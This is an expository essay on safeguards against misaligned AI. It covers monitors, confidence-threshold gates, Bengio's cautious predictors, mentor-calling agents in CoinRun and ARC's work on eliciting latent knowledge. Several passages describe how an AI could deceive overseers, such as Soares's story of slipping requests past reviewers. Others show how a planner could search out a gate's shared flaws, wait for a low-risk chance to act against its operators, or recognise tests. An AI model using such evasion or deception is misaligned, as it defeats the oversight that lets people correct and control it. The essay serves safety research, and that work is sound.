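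In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would all halt when the alarm went off, and ask whether engineers would instead retrain the AI until the alarm stopped. They also point out that no one would learn from an alarm how to build an AI that cares about good things.

The second point matters less for a safeguard than for the project of building a good AI. An alarm that leads the vault's owner to stop a theft is enough for the owner, even if nobody knows how to fix the AI. The first point is a prediction about companies, and it depends on the rules they work under and how much a halt would cost them.

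Some developers hope to use other AIs as monitors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if the scientists who build an AI can't work out what it is thinking, a weaker AI will probably have trouble too. They write that an AI smart enough to succeed is "liable to be dangerous in its own right" and unlikely to do exactly what its operators asked. On this view, developers would already need a trustworthy AI to serve as the monitor.

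This warning cannot apply to every device that reads activations. The probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not dangerous, but they detect concepts that engineers could label in advance. The warning is more plausible for a monitor that has to work out what an unfamiliar and very complicated plan will do, because that requires much more understanding. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a system with this understanding will also have goals of its own, and give little argument for this when they discuss monitoring. A reporter that shares the predictor's computation would avoid the need for a second highly capable AI, but it would also be part of the system it is meant to monitor.

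### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Even an accurate detector of deceptive thoughts might miss deception. Soares argued this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), where he supposed that training had taught an AI to drop any thought about misleading its operators.

In his example, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory. People review long or unusual instructions, which causes delays. The AI has learned not to think about getting around the reviewers, so it treats the delays as an ordinary technical obstacle. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format it also uses for strategy games and network routing, and searches for a solution there. It finds that it can get past the reviewers by waiting for a particular weekday and sending about a dozen much smaller requests first. The AI's detector for thoughts about evading review never reacts, because the detector has never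 had to work on graphs.

Soares called the story fanciful and did not expect real AIs to reason in exactly this way. He wanted to show that deception does not require a special kind of thought. If misleading the operators would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about its situation, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts may discover this one by combining methods that are harmless on their own.

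An AI can be trained not to think openly about deceiving people without losing much of its usefulness. But training it not to translate difficult problems into other forms would make it much less useful, because it needs to do that for ordinary work. For the same reason, Soares thought that success at penalizing deceptive thoughts in a less capable AI would be weak evidence of safety. A more capable AI would have more indirect ways to benefit from deception.

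He saw at least two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deception would never be useful, so that it could freely consider deception and decide against it. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that exploits the opportunity to deceive. He believed that people who propose penalizing deception are aiming for the second solution, and that it would require a much deeper understanding of the AI than they expect.

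The post *Thoughts on solving deep deception* gives an example in which nothing intended to deceive. Organisms selected to replicate got past an overseer whose checks did not closely track what he cared about. He finally solved the problem by watching for the specific outcome he did not want and stopping it as it began.

Operators of an AI could similarly look for the effects of its plans instead of looking for deceptive thoughts. In Soares's laboratory story, they might ask whether a proposed schedule makes it less likely that someone will review the instructions carefully. The graph in the story included the operators and how carefully each tends to check, so the AI had information that would help answer the question. *Deep Deceptiveness* is therefore a stronger argument against detecting or punishing deceptive thoughts than against using what the AI knows about the results of its plans.

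Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of ARC said that people who want AIs to be non-deceptive mostly want to train them to report their internal workings faithfully, not just to penalize deceptive behaviour. He also asked why an AI would get around its restrictions by such an elaborate route when something more mundane might do. Soares thought this was a fair question.

Soares answered that he had not written the essay as a critique of ARC's approach, and that a solution to ARC's problem in the worst case would teach researchers something about his own. But he expected shallow attempts to train honest reporting to fail in a similar way as AIs become more capable. The AI may fully understand its own workings and still not care to report them. This applies Bensinger's argument to reports. It is a serious objection to asking the AI and hoping that it wants to answer truthfully, but it has less force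 against a reporter trained separately from the AI's goals, if such training can be made to work.

### Concepts that come before goals

A developer can use an AI's concept of harm only if the AI has one that people would recognize. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that this was unlikely. He said the thoughts inside GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, were very probably so alien that little of them would translate into anything people could understand.

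Carlsmith disagrees. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train it to behave as they want. To predict the writing, the model must learn what people mean by words such as "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". It therefore already has these concepts when the later training shapes its goals, and Carlsmith thinks this makes the goals more likely to involve them.

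He contrasts this with evolution, a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares often use. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it could not give them the explicit goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes until recently. A language model, however, learns the concept of honesty long before its training ends.

Bensinger worried that developers would have to fix a seed AI's goals before it could understand them, and that teaching it the meaning of human language might turn out to be ten thousand separate problems. Language models undermine this part of his argument, because they have learned a great deal of that meaning from text without anyone solving those problems one by one. Developers can also use this understanding. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments help to train its behaviour.

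Carlsmith refers to Bensinger's phrase himself and grants that a model can know what honesty means without having any motive to be honest. But he gives a reason to think that knowledge is easier to connect to goals than it seemed in 2013, and some evidence that the two are often connected. Fairly simple training has produced models whose good behaviour carries over to many new situations. He complains that pessimists count strange and harmful behaviour as evidence for their view but do not count its absence as evidence against it.

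The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Researchers often find representations that people can recognize, but Carlsmith notes a serious selection effect, since researchers are more likely to notice and report the ones they understand. He finds it quite plausible that today's models have strange motives beneath their ordinary behaviour, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from taking power.

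Good behaviour so far also doesn't show what an AI will do when it can get away with more. Yudkowsky argued that an AI considers overthrowing its creators as a real option only once it expects to succeed, so training on milder versions of that choice may not carry over. Carlsmith says his argument gives no extra comfort about models that fake good behaviour during training.

Learning human concepts early helps a safeguard mainly by making the model's knowledge easier to find. If a model represents harm roughly as people do, engineers have a better chance of locating that representation with examples they can label. They could fit a probe before the training that shapes the model's goals, but they would have to keep testing it because that training might change the activations it reads.

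## Blocking actions by a confidence threshold

A probe for an AI's concept of harm only produces a number, and a threshold gate turns such a number into a decision. If *a* is an action the AI proposes and H is the event that harm follows, the gate blocks *a* whenever

P(H | a) > t

where P is somebody's estimate of the probability and t is a level the operators have chosen.

The right threshold t depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that letting a harmful plan through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then better on average whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 1,000, so t should be 0.1%.

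The right threshold t also depends on how often the AI acts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of ending in disaster, has about a 93% chance of disaster overall. To keep the total risk to 5% over 25 equally risky actions, the operators would have to set t at about 0.2%.

The hard part is getting an estimate that stays accurate for the actions a misaligned AI would propose. The AI could state the estimate itself, a probe could read it from the AI's activations, or a separate system could work it out.

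### An agent that asks for help

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut wants AIs to recognize when they are unsure and hand the decision to someone else. His example is a coffee-making robot trained on uncluttered worktops. If it later finds a vase in its way, it can't know from its training whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. People can't watch every robot all the time, but they could answer occasional requests for help.

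Plaut and his collaborators tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

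*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. At each step, a rule decided whether the mentor would choose the next move. Five of the rules used the agent's confidence in its moves. One, for example, called the mentor if the agent's most probable move had a probability below some threshold. The researchers varied the thresholds, ran each rule on 1,000 levels, and compared rules that called the mentor equally often.

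With each of the five rules, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, but it did significantly better when it called the mentor at random steps. With these rules, it rarely asked for help when it came to the coin and mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, when it had already made its mistake. The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training, but at best it did about as well as random asking.

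To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the test levels. One took the screen as input, and it called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal features as input, and it called the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. Its calls tended to come near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all.

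If so, no probe could have read the coin's position from those features. The agent could earn its reward by running right, so it did not need to track the coin. This limits the argument that a capable AI must already have the knowledge a safeguard needs, at least for an AI not trained to predict what it will see.

Plaut also reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor, once called, finishes the level. For the new random baseline, the researchers decided by chance at the start of each level whether to call the mentor.

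| Rule for calling the mentor | Trinh and colleagues, against asking at random steps | 2026 follow-up, against a random choice at the start of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's most probable move falls below a threshold | Worse | Better |
| Fixed chance of asking at every step | This was the baseline | Better |
| Anomaly detector | About equal at best | No better |
| Ensemble of networks | Not among the rules tested | No better |

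The two best rules in the follow-up were the simplest. One asks for help at random steps, regardless of what the agent sees. Plaut explains that this works because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably gone wrong, and because running to the wall does no damage in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

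An earlier study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), had an agent in CoinRun call for help when estimates from five networks indicated danger. When the networks had been trained on ten levels, accounting for disagreement between them improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. Dangers that developed over several steps were harder to predict.

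Confidence is more informative in language models. Plaut and his collaborators gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. A gate can use a signal like this even when the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if a model gives 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong, a threshold of 0.85 separates the two perfectly. The operators would need questions with known answers to find that threshold.

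In another experiment, the researchers told 12 language models to quit a task if they could not rule out harm. Over 144 simulated tasks, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers did not compare it with an instruction that only told the models to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

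Plaut's programme also includes a proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are.

Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He wants to use his method in training, to produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and therefore benefits from asking. He does not offer it as a way to catch a misaligned agent.

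A misaligned agent might also pass the confidence threshold while reporting its confidence accurately, because that confidence reflects how sure it is about the next move towards its own goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to reach the wall can be completely sure that it should jump over the coin.

### A cautious estimate from many theories

A separate system could estimate the harm instead, but it would also be uncertain about how the world works. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues asked how such a system could avoid underestimating harm. They imagined a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh a correct warning, so the committee can only be sure of not underestimating the harm if it uses the highest estimate.

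Real theories differ in plausibility, so the system gives each one a posterior probability, which combines how plausible it was beforehand with how well it explains the data. The system keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and all higher ones. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1%, 1% and 20%, respectively. The weighted average is about 2.4%, so a gate set at 5% would allow the action if it used that average. If α is 0.05, all three theories stay and the estimate is 20%, so the gate blocks the action. If α is 0.2, the least plausible theory is excluded and the estimate falls to 1%, so the gate allows the action.

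Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then the true theory stays on the committee at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The result holds even if the type of data changes over time. For independent data from a fixed source, they proved a simpler result in which a single cautious theory is enough once the system has seen enough data, though they did not specify how much.

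The gates were tested in a game where an agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α near zero, as this guarantee requires, there were few explosions, but the gate rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α near 1, the gate rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the plain average.

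The committee could help with the SmartVault. On one theory, harm occurs when the diamond is gone, and on another, when the camera records that it is gone. Both theories predict the same data until someone tampers with the camera, so evidence from before then can't favour either. If α is small enough, both will very probably stay on the committee. The gate can then block a plan to cover the lens because the first theory predicts harm, without anyone having to work out which theory is right.

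This depends on blocking the first instance of tampering, because once the camera gives false readings, the data will tend to favour the wrong theory. The true theory must also be among those the system considers, and working out which theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. Bengio and colleagues listed another open problem, ensuring that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

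### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A separate estimator could have its own goals and distort its answers to serve them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to prevent this by building a predictor that has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. They proposed the design in 2025 and set out a detailed safety argument for it the next year.

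*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the danger to how developers train today's models. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and later training rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. A system trained only to estimate probabilities should have no reason to distort its answers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

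Before training, the designers would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. An assertion on a Flat Earth website would become a record that the Flat Earth Society made it, which is true even though the assertion is false. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the assertion is true. The vault's owner could then ask whether the statement "the diamond is in the vault" is true, instead of what a guard would say.

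The gate in this design compares the chance of harm, p, if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 adds almost as much. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong if, say, a doctor urgently needs it.

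Training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Suppose the vault's owner moves guards in response to forecasts. If developers kept the version of the predictor that led to the fewest thefts, they would be selecting for forecasts that influence the owner, whether or not they are true. Under consequence-invariant training, developers can score forecasts only against the probabilities that a fixed set of past data supports. They can still train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. They can add effects they later observe to the data for a new predictor, but they can't use them to choose between versions of the current one. A company that picked the version its customers liked best would break this rule.

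The formal definition uses swaps between possible futures. A permitted swap σ leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities that the system assigned before seeing any data. Training minimizes a quantity J, and the definition requires that J(Q) = J(σQ) for any predictor Q, where σQ is the predictor's counterpart after the swap. A version of J that favoured predictors for making a fair coin land heads would fail this requirement, because swapping heads and tails would change its value.

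Bengio and colleagues illustrate the limits with the example of a number that moves up or down, partly in response to forecasts. A predictor with mirror symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it to −5. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. They also acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

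### Two arguments and their assumptions

Bengio and colleagues give two arguments for the design, one for accuracy and one for safety, and call both semi-formal. In the accuracy argument, they conclude that with enough data and computation, the predictor's answers approach the correct posterior probabilities and confident errors become rare. They assume that the range of theories includes a correct one, that the data are informative enough, and that the predictor interprets factual statements as people intend them. They also assume, without proof, that training converges on the posterior for the questions that come up in use. Even then, any predictor with finite training may be confidently wrong on some rare questions.

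The safety argument concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors. To help a long and complicated theft succeed, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fit together, while remaining accurate enough to score well in training. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare and that consequence-invariant training has no direct reason to find them. Their theorem states that

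probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

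The proof is short once C is assumed to exist, so the dispute is about whether C and R are small. A network trained only for accuracy might still develop goals, perhaps because being able to plan helps it predict what people will do. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would be dangerous only if the network also made a particular pattern of errors, and that training could favour this pattern only by accident. Their reply is a reason to expect C to be small, but it doesn't show that it is. The argument also assumes that a gate using the ideal posterior would be safe enough.

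Forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. If people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor estimate what would happen if a particular forecast were published, and would publish only a forecast that would still be correct afterwards. Several forecasts may pass this test, and choosing between them means choosing between outcomes. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

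They acknowledge that the design does not fully solve ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor has to state the reasons for its estimates in ordinary language, but its network might contain beliefs that never appear in those statements. They reply that hidden beliefs could do serious harm only by causing coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the claim that C and R are small.

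A separate predictor also requires more computation because it does not share the acting AI's. In the full design, developers would not start from an existing language model, though Bengio and colleagues think experiments with such models could provide useful evidence. According to Wiblin, training at full scale would be expensive, and LawZero has raised about $35 million.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its work as a formal safety case. The theorem covers misalignment that arises within the predictor, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computation, queries designed to mislead the predictor, or agents built on top of it. A gate for a misaligned AI has to handle all three of these excluded cases.

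### A planner that searches for the gate's errors

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. The gate passes every harmless plan, and it passes each harmful one with probability 1%, independently of the others. On average, one harmful plan passes. If the planner picks at random from the plans that pass, the chance that it picks a harmful one is about 1 in 10,000.

A planner that prefers harmful plans will pick one whenever any of them passes. The chance that the gate catches all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one passes with probability

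1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 harmful plans, the gate would almost certainly miss at least one. To keep the chance of any miss below 1% with 100 harmful plans, its miss rate could be no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

Errors on similar plans are probably correlated. For example, the gate might fail to detect one method of covering a camera and so miss every plan that uses it. In the table, the miss rate for each plan stays at 1% while the correlation between errors changes.

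| How the gate's errors go together | Chance that at least one of 100 harmful plans passes |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 63% |
| Ten groups of ten plans, with the gate catching or missing each whole group | 9.6% |
| One shared flaw, with the gate catching or missing all 100 | 1% |

In this calculation, shared errors make it less likely that a harmful plan gets past the gate, but much worse when one does, because a planner that discovers the shared flaw can use it repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that the planner does not know where the flaw is. If a gate misses 1% of test plans because it misses every plan that uses a photograph, a planner that works this out can get past the gate on its first attempt.

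Correlated errors have the opposite effect when operators add a second gate. If both gates miss 1% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, a plan gets past both with probability 0.01%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through falls to about 1%. If both gates miss exactly the same plans, the chance stays at 63%. A second gate is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, as in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

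Search also weakens LawZero's safety argument when the predictor is used to check a hostile planner's actions. The argument relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors by the predictor, but a planner can supply the coordination by proposing only actions the predictor happens to misjudge. A predictor with no goals and only scattered errors could then let a harmful plan through. The theorem would still hold, but many more predictors might count as dangerous, and R might no longer be small.

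### The AI's own threshold for acting

A misaligned AI may also have a threshold, which is the chance of success above which it would act against its operators. Take again the planner that scores a plan its operators would object to at 10, an acceptable plan at 6 and a shutdown at zero. It picks the first plan if its chance of success, p, is above 60%. In general, an AI like this acts against its operators if

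p > (V_obey − V_caught) / (V_success − V_caught)

where each V is the value the AI places on that result. This is an analysis based on expected value, not an experimental finding, and a real AI might not weigh its options this way.

Operators could try to keep p below the threshold by monitoring the AI more closely, which might work even if no one knows what the AI believes. But to check that it is working, or to build a gate that reacts when p gets too high, they would need the AI's estimate of p, which they would have to ask for or read from its activations. The AI would have a strong reason to understate it, since a high answer would lead the operators to tighten their controls. They would also need to know what the AI values, because that determines the threshold.

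The AI's obedience reveals little about how close it is to acting, since in this example an AI that puts its chance of success at 5% behaves just like one that puts it at 59%. The chance also varies between opportunities, so the AI can wait for one where it exceeds the threshold. An overconfident AI might act too early and get caught, whereas a well-calibrated one would wait until it was likely to succeed. Operators could stage a false opportunity, but the result would mean little if the AI recognized the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can recognize evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

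### Testing a gate against search

An average error rate on a fixed set of plans cannot show that a gate will withstand a planner that looks for its errors. In a better test, researchers would reward a planner for causing harm in a simulation and let it propose plans, see the gate's verdicts and try again. They would judge harm from the simulation's true state, because a planner that fools the gate's cameras might fool the researchers' cameras too.

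They could then measure how often at least one harmful plan passes as the number of attempts grows. If the gate misses each harmful plan independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of N harmful plans passes should be about 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ. A faster rise would suggest that the planner is learning where the gate fails. The gate would need to keep this chance acceptably low, even when the planner makes more attempts than the real AI could, without blocking most harmless plans.

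Researchers should repeat the test with planners that can see the gate's internal workings, since a misaligned AI might gain access to them. If they retrain the gate on the plans that got through, they need to test it again with a new planner. They would also need many runs. If no harmful plan passes in 3,000 independent runs, they can be about 95% confident that the chance of one passing is below 0.1% per run.

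The lever game from 2024 would be an easy place to start. Its agent preferred high rewards, which sometimes caused explosions, but did not try to find the gate's mistakes. Researchers could reward an agent for causing explosions and let it learn which levers the gate wrongly allows. In CoinRun, they could make reaching the wall fatal, as Plaut has suggested, and train the agent to reach it without triggering a call to the mentor. A gate that failed these tests would be unlikely to stop a more capable planner, and one that passed would still need testing against planners as capable as the AI it is meant to restrain.

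## Training an AI to report what it knows

Asking the SmartVault's AI about the diamond protects the vault only if the AI answers truthfully even when the footage would fool everyone. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that there may be a way to train such an AI, but that ordinary training does not guarantee truthful answers. Their argument does not depend on the AI wanting to hide anything, because even a predictor with no goals could end up with a reporter that gives false answers.

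### Training on cases people can check

Developers first train the predictor until it forecasts camera footage well, then attach the reporter. To teach the reporter to answer questions, they let a weak AI operate the vault. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone watching. People study the footage and the AI's actions and answer questions about what happened. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers have to leave out tampering that nobody can detect, because the people labelling it would give the wrong answer.

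Christiano and colleagues at first found it plausible that the reporter would also answer correctly about the cases left out, but they then looked for ways it could fail. They described their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes an AI for which it would not work. One believable failure is enough to reject a proposal, even if most AIs would turn out differently. They were this strict because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

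### Two reporters with the same training score

In the breaker's example, the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the variables that point to it, and multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

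Here paᵢ stands for the values of the variables that point to xᵢ. A variable may be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as detailed as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of all the other variables, and reads off the probabilities for the next stretch of footage.

The people who label the data have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions about the room into the human variables and answers from those. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

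Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robber will replace the camera's picture so well that nobody could notice. The predictor puts the chance that the diamond is still in the room at 1%, and the direct translator reports 1%. A person who doesn't understand the plan might put the chance of a theft at 5%, and the chance that a thief could leave a perfect picture behind at 1 in 1,000. If the camera always shows the diamond when it is there, then after seeing it in the footage the person should put the chance that it is safe at

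0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99995

The human simulator therefore reports a safe diamond with near certainty.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap catches the robber | The diamond | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| The robber takes it after clumsily covering the lens | An obvious fake | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
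| The robber takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | The diamond | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

Only the first three cases can appear in training with reliable labels. Even if every label is correct, the two reporters get the same score on these cases, so the data do not favour either one. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues thought developers could limit this advantage by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and by having an AI point out how the person might be wrong.

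Christiano and colleagues granted that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but saw no reason why this would make an honest reporter easier to train. Their example shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Looking for better examples

Developers could discourage a reporter from copying a human observer by training it on cases where they know the true outcome but the observer is fooled. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right. Even the second reporter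 would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would always be practical. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The researchers wanted a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original AI.

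Imitative generalization, a more speculative proposal, is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. People would then use the improved picture to label examples. If the search worked, they could in principle know as much as the predictor. However, the picture that gives the best predictions might not contain anything recognizable as a diamond or a robber.

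### When the AI's concepts differ from people's

Christiano and colleagues worked through this problem, ontology mismatch, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. In their example, the grid is the whole world. The AI has learned the rules and models individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They explain changes in these numbers by imagining objects, such as D, which has size five and moves diagonally.

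Suppose a person asks whether there is a D at a certain place. A direct translator needs to know which arrangement of live cells people have been calling D, and then it can add up the probabilities of all the histories in which that arrangement appears there. But nothing in the AI's model is labeled "D", and the people can't describe the arrangement because they have never seen a cell. A human simulator can answer without knowing the arrangement, because it converts the cells into counts and works out what a person would infer from them. If something else produced the same counts, the simulator would report a D that isn't there.

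Christiano and colleagues expected real mismatches to be less tidy than this, and worried more about AIs whose concepts don't match any that people would recognize. Carlsmith points out that language models learn human concepts from text, which is a reason to expect less of this problem in them, but human concepts would be less useful to a predictor trained mainly on camera footage.

They also hoped that the right translation might be obvious once someone found it. They imagined people receiving the code that runs their universe. Discovering the universe's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few years. They could not say how people would check that a proposed match was correct.

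### Deciding that the AI knew better

A reporter's wrong answer counts as a failure to report knowledge only if the predictor knew the right one. The informal criteria for this include two conditions. The right and wrong answers must be very different, so a slightly inaccurate estimate does not count, and the knowledge must have helped the predictor make this particular prediction. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will later tear. That forecast would have been wrong if nobody had tampered with the camera. If the reporter says that nobody did, the predictor's ignorance is a poor explanation for the answer.

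Christiano and colleagues did not claim that these conditions are necessary for knowledge, and they had no way to test for them in an arbitrary network. They did not need a test because the human simulator fails even in the clearest cases. Operators evaluating a reporter in a real AI would need something more precise.

### Why narrow questions might be enough

The reporter is meant to answer narrow questions, which people already understand and which anyone who knew what was happening could answer clearly. Whether the diamond is in the room is a narrow question, unlike whether a plan is good for humanity.

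Suppose a camera shows people living safely. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera may be pointing at a film, the people may be actors, or someone may have replaced them with lookalike machines. In each case, somebody had to do extra work to make the footage look normal. The reporter only has to reveal that the ordinary explanation is false, not describe the technology involved. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, since people would then know that something is wrong.

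They thought this might be enough for safety because people could leave harder questions to their future selves, as long as the AI keeps them safe and gives them room to become wiser. In their sketch of how this could guide a powerful AI, a person judges only the next 24 hours and picks the possible future version of themselves they most trust. That version picks the next, and so on, until one version understands enough to judge the AI's long-term plans. The sketch assumes that the AI can keep people safe while it carries out complicated plans, and that people reason sensibly at each step.

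Narrow answers would miss some kinds of harm. In one example, a person watches a skillfully designed ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing happens in between that the person would recognize as manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing many possible futures in which the person sees a different advertisement. If hardly any of these versions of the person value paperclips, the AI should not act on the wishes of the few that do. They called this their best guess and were unsure whether an AI could answer so many questions about what might have happened instead.

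An owner who only wants to veto dangerous plans does not need a chain of future selves, although a plan that works through slow manipulation could still get past the veto.

### A predictor that contains an agent

Training might also produce a predictor that contains an agent, which uses a model of the world to choose steps that will earn a good score. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues discuss such learned optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. The agent might answer honestly during training because honest answers score well. But a powerful agent would probably recognize questions that could not have come from training, and Christiano and colleagues thought it quite possible that its answers to those would go badly wrong.

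They mainly hoped to learn what the agent knows without learning the agent itself. They illustrated this with Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, which eventually seizes power and forces people to rate every cake 10 out of 10. To get Cakey's knowledge without Cakey, developers could use imitative generalization to search for instructions that let people, with help from AI assistants, bake cakes as good as Cakey's. An agent includes both a model of the world and the machinery that uses it, so the model alone might be simpler than the whole agent, and a search that favours simple solutions might find it first. People would then use that knowledge to make the decisions themselves.

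Translation is again a problem. The most useful instruction may be to run an enormous simulation that nobody can interpret, and people who blindly follow the simulation's advice can't tell whether a plan is dangerous. The approach is also mainly a way to avoid training a misaligned AI, so it is less useful to operators who already have one.

Another idea was to require evidence with every answer, such as a demonstration that the answer came from the fastest method that does well on questions people can check. An agent might store knowledge in several places, including the calculations it does as it works, and developers would have to extract it from each one.

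Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had very little idea how hard this would be. It might be straightforward once they had solved translation, or it might contain most of the difficulty, and they could not say whether translation was 50% or only 5% of what remained. This is a large gap for a safeguard against a misaligned AI, because the part they studied most closely does not involve an agent.

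### From honest answers to unusual explanations

In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors' views differed. Nearly five years later, ARC is still looking for a solution, using a different approach.

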